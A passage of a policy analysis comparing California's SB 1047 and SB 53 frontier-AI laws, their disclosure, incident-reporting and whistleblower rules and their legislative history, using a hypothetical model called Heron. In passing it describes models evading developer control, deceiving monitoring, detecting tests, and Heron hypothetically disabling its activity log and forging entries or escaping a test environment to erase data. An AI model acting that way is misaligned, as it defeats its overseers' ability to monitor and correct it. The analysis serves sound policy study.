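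Outside researchers who look for dangerous flaws in AI models often risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of service forbid it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore recommends a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. It also calls for a way to pass their findings to every affected company, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

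The group suggested that legislators consider protecting whistleblowers who report risks in good faith even when the company has broken no law, such as an employee who discovers that managers released a model in breach of the company's own safety policy. It also raised the possibility of covering contractors, but noted the extra cost. In comments from the Institute for Law & AI titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) praised such protections as "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions".

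The group proposed a system for reporting harm that occurs after release, like those for aircraft accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report certain incidents to the government, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of reportable events would start short, to avoid overwhelming officials with trivial reports, and grow as they learned more. Agencies would then pass each report to whichever regulator already had authority over the problem.

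The group thought legislators should choose thresholds that suit each rule's purpose. It advised against relying on general measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because small companies can build powerful models. Like Heim and Koessler, it accepted training compute only as a first filter. It saw more promise in a model's test results or number of users, although a developer cannot know these before training.

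### Licensing, liability and duties before release

The group neither proposed nor argued against a licence or any other approval step for AI models. It took the following positions on the main parts of SB 1047:

| SB 1047 | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |
|---|---|
| Safety protocol before training | Developers should publish their safety practices; no requirement to do so before training |
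| Shutdown capability | Silent |
| Assessment before release | Developers should disclose their tests; no clear duty to test |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Silent |
| Annual outside audit | Supports independent assessment, but does not say that the law should compel audits |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Supports compulsory reports; no deadline |
| Whistleblower protection | Supports it, with options for how far it should extend |
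| Fines and injunctions | No proposal |

The group came closest to proposing a duty to test models before release when it discussed incident reports. It suggested that a developer might be exempted from compulsory reporting if it did enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This seems a poor trade, because incident reports would be most valuable when tests miss a danger. The group itself warned that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so tests may miss dangers that appear in ordinary use.

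The report also recognised that a model can be dangerous before release. It noted that biosecurity rules cover work inside a laboratory whether or not anything leaves the building. It called oversight of internal AI testing "critical" but did not say what developers should be required to do.

The group discussed liability mainly as a reason for companies to welcome disclosure. It argued that a developer that could show good safety practices would have less to fear from lawsuits, and one with poor practices would have more. It mentioned insurance once, as an example of how to make companies bear the costs of harm. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, had sent the group separate comments on liability and insurance, but the final report does not recommend who should pay when a model causes harm.

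### Whether disclosure leads to evidence and action

A duty to publish test results produces little evidence if the developer does not test. Suppose Heron's developer ran one easy test for biological risk and described it truthfully. It would have met a simple disclosure rule, but the public would still not know whether Heron was dangerous. A harder test might produce results that future plaintiffs could use against the developer.

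The group answered that thousands of outside researchers could also test models, and that developers would compete to appear safe once the public could compare them, which it called a "race to the top". Some evidence supports the second claim. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025) cites a rise in developers' average score on the transparency index from 37 to 58 out of 100 between October 2023 and May 2024. However, the 2024 scores used reports that the developers had submitted, which may explain part of the rise. A higher transparency score also does not mean that a model is safer. Most outside researchers can test Heron only after its release, so their testing cannot replace a duty on the developer to test it beforehand.

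Developers may also fail to report what they find. The group admitted that compliance is low even in some compulsory systems, such as those for vaccine side effects. It wrote that reporting works best when regulators and companies both want to solve the problem, or when the law gives people an incentive to come forward. A developer whose own carelessness caused an incident has a reason to keep quiet, though whistleblowers might report some of these incidents.

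The group relied mostly on existing regulators to act on the evidence, since they could use their current powers and tell legislators what was missing. It also recommended a "concrete plan of action" for using disclosed information, to avoid "transparency washing", or disclosure that changes nothing. It did not write such a plan or say who should carry it out.

That answer is reasonable for harms that build up slowly, such as those from biased hiring software, which regulators can investigate under discrimination law. It is much weaker if Heron's developer reports an alarming test result and plans to release the model next week. The Legislature could not pass a law in time, and the group did not identify an agency that could stop the release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) made this objection to the law that followed, arguing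 that officials who learn of an imminent catastrophe need legal authority to respond. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that SB 53 had created no dedicated regulator or binding regulatory authority.

### The Carnegie study of November 2026

Singer returned to the subject as lead writer of *Trust but Verify*, which he published on 10 November 2026 with Ziosi and eleven others, including Cuéllar, Klaus and Kohler. They wrote that once-hypothetical dangers were now "serious, documented concerns". Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, and they expected such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

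They still thought the approach was right. In their view, the evidence dilemma remained, and SB 53 was a "critical first step" that would inform later policies but should not be the "final chapter". They wrote that California needed better ways to evaluate models and had to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents. It also had to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make models improve very quickly.

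These are largely the weak points in the original argument. The people who identified them had helped design the approach, so they were not detached judges of it. By the time the study appeared, Cuéllar had also moved to Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 regulates, as the study disclosed.

The report also predicted that many governments would want confidence in a model's safety testing "before they allow models to be deployed". Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 gave officials the power to refuse permission for deployment.

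## What SB 53 requires

Since 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, describe each new model when they release it, and report certain incidents to the state. Developers write the plans themselves, so a company's duties depend heavily on what it has promised.

### Who has to comply

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, so a developer could cross the threshold by improving a model it had already released. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model.

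Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so the imaginary model Heron would be covered even if cheaper computing cut its training cost from $150 million to $60 million. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition refers to the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use.

Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies under common control must add their revenues together, so a technology giant could not avoid the duties by training a model in a subsidiary. A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold almost nothing would not count as large. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the increase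 in the threshold from $100 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

An earlier version would also have let the attorney general adjust these definitions by regulation. Under the final text, the California Department of Technology recommends changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. The department invited public comments on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* and said it would consider those it received before June 2026. In the law's opening findings, the Legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it might then need to legislate again. Newsom had made a similar point about smaller models in opposing SB 1047.

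### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

- it gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
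- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, lists the scale of harm and the three routes to it as alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is. The definition requires both, so a model that evades its user's control poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if the likely harm is also large enough.

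The definition leaves out some disasters that SB 1047 would have covered. If a criminal directed Heron step by step through an attack on a power grid, a human would be supervising the model, so the attack would seem to fall outside all three routes. SB 1047 expressly covered models that gave precise instructions for such attacks. It also counted damage from a series of cyberattacks and had a catch-all category for comparably severe harms, whereas SB 53 requires a single incident of a listed kind. Both texts exclude harm from information that is already publicly available. SB 53 also excludes declines in share prices and lawful activity by the federal government.

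### The framework and the duty to follow it

A large frontier developer must write, carry out and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and testing whether a model has reached them;
3. applying safeguards in response to the test results;
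4. reviewing the tests and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting unreleased weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes;
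10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The Legislature set no minimum standard for any of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, Heron's developer could write under the fifth heading that it does not use outside testers. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

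Leading developers already published similar documents voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those commitments into something the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. The law's main legal change is to require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If Heron promises in its framework that two outside laboratories will test every model for three weeks before release, but gives only one laboratory access for three days, it has broken the law.

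Vaguer promises are harder to enforce. If the framework says that the company will release a dangerous model only after reducing the risk to "an acceptable level", the attorney general would have to prove that the company had not reached a level it never defined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a paper on how to grade these documents, concludes that what constitutes a violation "remains legally unclear". SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by requiring protocols specific enough for an outsider to check. SB 53 has no such rule, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

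A developer can also change the promises in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Heron's developer could apparently drop the three-week testing rule on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. In the meantime, SB 53 would bar it from making misleading statements about its compliance. SB 1047 would have allowed the same 30 days, but a developer that weakened its protocol would still have had to take reasonable care.

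The state also has no routine way to find out whether a company is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Release day

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, or at the same moment. For a smaller developer, the report contains only basic facts:

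- the company's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework for that model. It can include these summaries in a system card, the technical document many developers already publish with a new model.

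Suppose Heron's developer now has $2 billion in annual revenue. It can publish the report and release the model to customers at the same time. It does not have to send the report to Cal OES or the attorney general, and no official has to read it before the release. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the Legislature for choosing disclosure and incident reports instead of "pre-deployment approvals".

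The developer can release a model despite alarming test results unless its own framework rules that out. For example, Heron might give expert-level help with a biological weapon in testing, and its safeguards might block only nine in ten such requests. If the developer has committed in its framework to withholding any model with that result, releasing Heron is a violation, and the attorney general can sue for a fine afterwards. If the framework says only that managers will weigh the benefits against the risks, they can do so and release Heron. Either way, the company must summarise the result truthfully.

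Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted protocol on request, but SB 53 contains no equivalent right.

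### Internal use

The transparency report is due only when the company makes a model available to others. The company could use Heron to write its own software for months without publishing anything about it. Giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as a release either.

For this period, SB 53 relies on the framework and on confidential reports. A large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells Cal OES in writing. Developers submit them through a portal run by the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

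The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered these summaries particularly important because the most serious risks might appear well before release. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment", and does not separately require the developer to do one. If the company has not committed in its framework to assessing internal use, it may have nothing to send. A quarterly summary could also arrive weeks after Heron started working as an agent inside the company.

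An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The final text exempts them from public records requests and requires Cal OES to limit access to staff who need the information. The Legislature gave the office no instructions for responding to a worrying summary and no power to make a company stop using a model.

### Misleading statements

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

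The exception would not protect Heron's developer if it announced that the model had passed every biological test when it had failed two, but it probably would if the developer had relied on a careful test that later turned out to be flawed. The ban on false statements gives the published reports much of their value, because a summary of test results is of little use if the company can invent them. The ban does not stop a developer from running few tests and describing them accurately.

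### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, large and small, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. There are four kinds:

1. someone accesses or modifies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
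4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES unless somebody was hurt as a result. SB 1047 would very likely have required a report.

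Property damage counts only under the second kind of incident, and presumably only above $1 billion. Suppose Heron escaped from a test environment and erased another company's customer records, causing $20 million in losses but no injuries. Heron's developer would have to report this only if Heron had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth kind describes. The Future of Privacy Forum lists major property damage from a loss of control as reportable, but the chaptered text does not. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that an attack by OpenAI's agents fell outside the law.

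The fourth kind is the only one that can give the state a warning before anyone is harmed. If Heron disabled its activity log during ordinary programming work and then forged the missing entries, the developer might have to report it, but not if testers had set up the situation to see whether Heron would do this. Deceiving a customer would not count, because the model must deceive its developer. The episode must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

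The Legislature had considered a broader definition. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the late changes included narrowing some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee, the report to Cal OES is still due within 15 days. So if Heron's developer discovered on 1 June that the model was interfering with hospital equipment and had injured a patient, it would have to alert an authority by 2 June and file its report by 16 June.

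The deadline for reporting a safety incident under SB 53 starts only when the company discovers the incident. A reasonable belief that one had occurred would have been enough under SB 1047, so SB 53 may give a company more time while it investigates.

The report can be short. Developers must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in plain language and state whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can submit reports too. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It may let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead, even if that rule does not require them to inform California.

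Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but Cal OES or the attorney general may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out identifying details.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee on Heron's biological testing team would qualify, but a programmer who saw the team's results might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The amendments removed protection for contractors, although some summaries still include them. SB 1047 would have protected employees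 generally, as well as contractors and unpaid safety advisers.

Protected employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground covers dangerous activities that don't break SB 53. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but it offers less help when a dangerous activity is legal.

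Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints, send monthly updates to each person who files one, and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a complaint does not receive it.

The rules for lawsuits favour the employee. If she shows that her warning probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary court order, which stays in force during an appeal. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from speaking up.

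### Penalties

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and there are four grounds:

- failing to publish or submit a required document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Higher figures in some summaries probably come from an earlier version of the bill, which allowed penalties of up to $10 million. The Legislature did not explain how to count violations. If Heron's developer skipped the same promised test for five models, a court might find one violation or five.

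The maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Such a company could easily treat it as a cost of releasing Heron a month before a competitor, though bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits might still deter it. However, unlike SB 1047's largest fines, the penalty does not depend on harm or an imminent threat, so the attorney general could sue over a missing report the day after a release.

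Smaller frontier developers must publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A small company that concealed an incident would break SB 53 without facing a fine under it.

SB 53 also does not provide for the attorney general to obtain an injunction, and it mentions injunctions only for protected employees. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general might ask for an order under California's general statute on unlawful business practices. But that order would have to rest on a violation of SB 53, such as a missing report or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A judge could not use SB 53 to block Heron's release simply because the model was too dangerous.

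### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

| | SB 1047, as sent to Newsom | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and large fine-tunes of them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Duties before training | Secure the model, build a shutdown capability, adopt and publish a safety and security protocol | None tied to the start of training |
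| Duties before release | Assess the model, keep test records, take reasonable care over safeguards and traceability | Publish a transparency report by the time of release; large developers must also follow their own frameworks |
| Ban on risky release | Yes, if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No, unless the developer's framework contains one |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to carry out a full shutdown | No requirement |
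| Audits | Annual outside audit from 2026 | None; the framework must describe the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours; a demonstrable increase in risk is enough | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people; three of the four kinds require actual harm |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only; no harm needed |
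| Injunctions | Attorney general could seek one | No provision for the attorney general |

An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits starting in 2030, but during 2025 the Legislature removed them along with the other provisions that opponents disliked. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, which again depends on funding from the Legislature.

### Which pre-deployment obligations survived

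Two pre-release obligations remain. Every frontier developer must have its transparency report ready when it releases a model, and a large developer must first take any pre-release steps it committed to in its framework. The state may also receive the confidential summaries of internal-use risk before a release, but they are due on a calendar schedule regardless of the company's plans for the model.

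SB 53 omits SB 1047's duties to secure a model and build a shutdown capability before training. Under SB 53, a company training its first frontier model becomes a frontier developer only once training has begun. The law also omits the duties to assess every model and to take reasonable care over its safeguards, and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The Legislature wrote in its findings that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", but that finding imposes no duty.

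In exchange, the public learns more about testing. SB 1047 did not require companies to publish their test results, but SB 53 requires Heron's developer to publish a summary of its results by release day, when customers and outside researchers can use it.

A developer can also bind itself to most of the SB 1047 duties that SB 53 omits by writing them into its framework. If Heron promises there to have a working shutdown switch, allow a month of outside testing and release nothing above a stated level of risk, it must keep those promises or change the framework. A competitor that makes no such promises has fewer duties before release, and so fewer ways to break the law.

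## Why SB 53 has no approval step

Wiener never included an approval step in SB 53. SB 1047 had none either, and in 2024 he called licensing "overly invasive". The 2025 negotiations were about how much a developer would have to disclose and whether anyone outside the company would check it. Developers won most of those arguments in the last two weeks of the session.

### January to July 2025

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At that stage the bill mainly contained protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

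A more ambitious bill might have been wasted effort, because the governor's expert group had not finished its report and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". On 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and a week later Wiener rewrote SB 53.

Senator Scott Wiener announced the new text on 9 July. It required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and a report on each new model. Wiener said in his press release that it would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, and he ended one social media message about the amendments with the words "No liability." MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he called the text "a working draft" and asked for comments.

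This draft regulated the release decision more directly than the final law does. If releasing Heron would pose a catastrophic risk, its developer would have had to publish its reasons for going ahead by release day, explain how it had reached the decision and disclose the limits of its tests. The developer could still have released the model.

On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, made the bill stricter with Wiener's agreement. Its analysis for the hearing, *SB 53* (2025), describes the changes. Developers would have to explain every release, whether or not they thought it dangerous. They would have to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but they would not have to build that ability. They would also have to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed a danger threshold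 in their own safety plan.

That last duty could have given the state a warning before release. If Heron's developer had found on 1 March that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons, the attorney general would have heard by 16 March, perhaps weeks before customers could use the model. The bill gave the attorney general no power to stop the release.

The committee also added yearly outside audits. An auditor would check whether a developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was clear enough to judge. The committee argued that developers, like students grading their own exams, could not be expected to assess themselves with complete honesty. It put off the audits until 2030 because commenters on the expert group's draft had complained that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed evaluation standards.

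Even at its strictest, the bill let developers decide what their safety plans would contain, though they would then have to follow them. *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) quotes Bauer-Kahan as saying that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols".

### The late amendments

The audits were still in the bill when it reached the Assembly Committee on Appropriations on 20 August, according to the committee's *SB 53* (2025). The committee narrowed the bill on 29 August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento’s To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the audits were removed that week and that the revenue threshold for a large developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million.

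A second round of amendments followed on the Assembly floor on 5 September. These probably narrowed the whistleblower protections, since Transformer still described them as covering contractors shortly before. The narrower incident definitions were added after the July hearing and appear in the 5 September text, but the legislative record doesn't give an exact date.

| | After the July hearing | As signed |
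|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Developer must publish them | No such duty |
| Ability to shut down its own copies | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No such duty |
| Model first crosses a danger threshold | Developer must report it | No such duty |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer must always report it | Only if someone dies or is injured |
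| Loss of control of a model | Report after death, injury or loss of property | Report after death or injury |
| Whistleblowers | Protection extends to contractors and outside testing firms | Only employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

It is fairly clear that Newsom's staff helped to settle the September changes before the bill reached his desk. When the amended bill went back to Bauer-Kahan's committee on 11 September, Wiener told members that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. By Wiener's account, the governor's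 staff had offered no such input on SB 1047.

Several of the cuts also match objections in a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. The groups opposed counting contractors as employees, definitions of risks and incidents that they considered vague, and the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered. By September, Wiener had at least partly conceded all three points.

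It is harder to trace who asked for the audits to be removed. The trade groups' July letter addressed the text of 8 July, which did not require audits. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among changes made "to address opposition concerns", but did not name any opponent who had asked for it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The timing of the removal is consistent with that account but does not show who lobbied for it.

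The trade groups got some of what they wanted, but not a minimum of 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The July amendments had offered 30 days for minor violations, but the final law contains no grace period.

The law firm Steptoe writes that earlier proposals would have required a "kill switch". SB 1047 would have, but SB 53 would only have made developers disclose whether they had one.

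### Where the companies and advocates stood

Opponents were much quieter than in 2024. According to Transformer, they complained mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. They said SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws.

OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Governor Newsom on 11 August 2025 to treat some developers as already complying with California's rules (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A company would qualify by signing either the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code and had already committed to federal testing.

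Lehane argued that national bodies could run tests "that a state simply cannot do", because some require secret information and national security experts. He also warned against an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a state environmental review law that builders often blame for delays. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and complained about some 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures.

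His point about testing was serious, but it did not support his remedy. SB 53 required companies to publish what they had found, without requiring California to test anything. The European code does not require companies to publish their safety frameworks in full, so under OpenAI's proposal, Heron's developer could have complied with California law while disclosing less to the public.

The final law gives OpenAI a small part of what it wanted by letting Cal OES accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's.

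Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's appeal for harmony "very disingenuous", because the company had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected it just wanted fewer bills. Transformer, which quotes him, also cites a Politico report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democrats over the previous year. A year later, after security incidents of its own, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

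In August 2025 Meta launched a super PAC, a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums, to influence elections in California. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, Leading the Future. Transformer says both groups aimed to discourage AI regulation. They may have worried legislators facing re-election, but there is no evidence that they changed any particular clause of SB 53.

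None of these three companies appears on the committee's September list of opponents. When Diane Dixon, the committee's vice-chair, asked Wiener at the hearing why the large platforms had taken no position, he replied, "I can't speak for them."

Trade associations opposed SB 53 openly. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless the Legislature amended it further. They repeated Newsom's argument from his veto of SB 1047 that small models can be dangerous too, and quoted the expert group's warning against thresholds based on a company's size. Taken at face value, these objections would support regulating more companies. The Consumer Technology Association asked Newsom to veto SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

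Anthropic was the only leading developer to endorse SB 53. It was not on the committee's list of supporters in July, and its letter of support describes terms that appeared only in the September text. Anthropic praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and warned that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes.

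A year before SB 53 passed, Anthropic's chief executive warned Newsom against relying only on published plans. SB 53 goes slightly further by requiring large developers to follow their plans, but it lacks the stronger incentives the executive wanted, such as liability for catastrophes.

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. They presented the bill's modesty as an advantage. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) prints a letter in which the Secure AI Project and other advocates called the new requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Billen told the September hearing that SB 53 would be the first law to hold companies to their promises.

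### What Wiener and Newsom said

Wiener described the bill to the committee as "very light touch". He denied that safety and innovation were in conflict, and argued that a serious accident in an unregulated industry would provoke a harsher reaction later. He said Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law, so he was not waiting for it to regulate AI. He expected a California law to influence the rest of the country.

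Newsom made a similar point when he signed SB 53 on 29 September. In his signing message, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, he presented the bill as a blueprint for "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while there was no comprehensive federal AI framework.

In these statements, both men explained why they wanted a moderate law. Neither mentioned a licence or needed to, since nobody in the negotiations was asking for one.

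### How much the veto explains

Wiener needed Newsom's signature more than he needed votes. The Assembly passed the final bill by 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted it by 29 to 8 the next day. Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the Legislature almost never overrides one. The Senate had given SB 1047 one more vote, and Newsom still vetoed it. A stronger version of SB 53 would probably have passed too, but it would also have needed his signature.

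SB 53's July text already lacked the duty of reasonable care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the compulsory shutdown switch before the late bargaining began. The veto is the most likely reason. Newsom had called SB 1047's standards "stringent" without saying which ones he objected to, so a cautious author would leave out all of them.

This explanation fits the audits less well. Wiener accepted them in July and gave them up in late August, so he evidently did not think at first that they would doom the bill. The SB 1047 veto still matters, because it made the threat of a second veto believable during the negotiations.

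The veto cannot explain why SB 53 has no approval step, because SB 1047 never had one either. Even its first draft, in February 2024, let a developer certify its own model and start training without waiting for the state to respond. Wiener therefore did not give up an approval step to win Newsom's support.

### The expert report

The expert group's recommendations explain what SB 53 includes better than what it leaves out. Wiener drew largely on them for the provisions on published safety plans and incident reports. The bill already included whistleblower protections when the group published its final report, which supported such protections. The group had not proposed a licence, a shutdown duty or a ban on risky releases, so Wiener could leave these out and still say he was following the governor's own experts.

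Billen told the committee that the September amendments brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations, and some did, such as the requirement that smaller developers publish basic reports. Others moved it further away, so the group's advice can hardly explain them. The group had supported independent assessment of models, but the Legislature removed the audits. It had suggested that lawmakers consider protecting contractors, but the Legislature removed their protections. It had also advised against general measures of company size, but the final bill relied on a revenue threshold five times as high as July's.

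### The threat from Washington

The risk of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, remained after the vote of 1 July. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration threatened action against states whose AI rules it considered too burdensome, according to Steptoe. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reports that Congress was again discussing a moratorium by the time SB 53 reached Newsom.

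The threat of a federal ban on state AI laws may have encouraged restraint, since a president who wanted to show that states were overburdening the industry would have had difficulty using a law that mostly repeated the companies' own promises as an example. But a general ban would have blocked a disclosure law as well as a licensing law, so weakening SB 53 offered no reliable protection. The timing also counts against this explanation. Wiener expanded the bill a week after the U.S. Senate had removed the proposed ban, and the cuts came nearly two months later, during talks with the governor's staff and the industry.

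### Existing company frameworks

It was easy to require what the leading developers already did. Wiener told the hearing that these companies had all made safety commitments and that the bill asked them to be transparent about those commitments. A company that already published a safety framework would find it hard to argue that having to publish one would ruin it.

Developers' habit of publishing frameworks does much to explain why disclosure became the basis of SB 53, and may also explain why nothing stronger did. Developers had promised to test their models and sometimes to hold them back, but no framework obliged a company to wait for a government's consent. A legislator who wanted an approval step would have had to create it from scratch and defend it against companies that had never agreed to anything similar. Sam Altman had proposed a federal licence in 2023, but two years later OpenAI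 was asking California to defer to the federal government and the EU.

### Who would have judged the models

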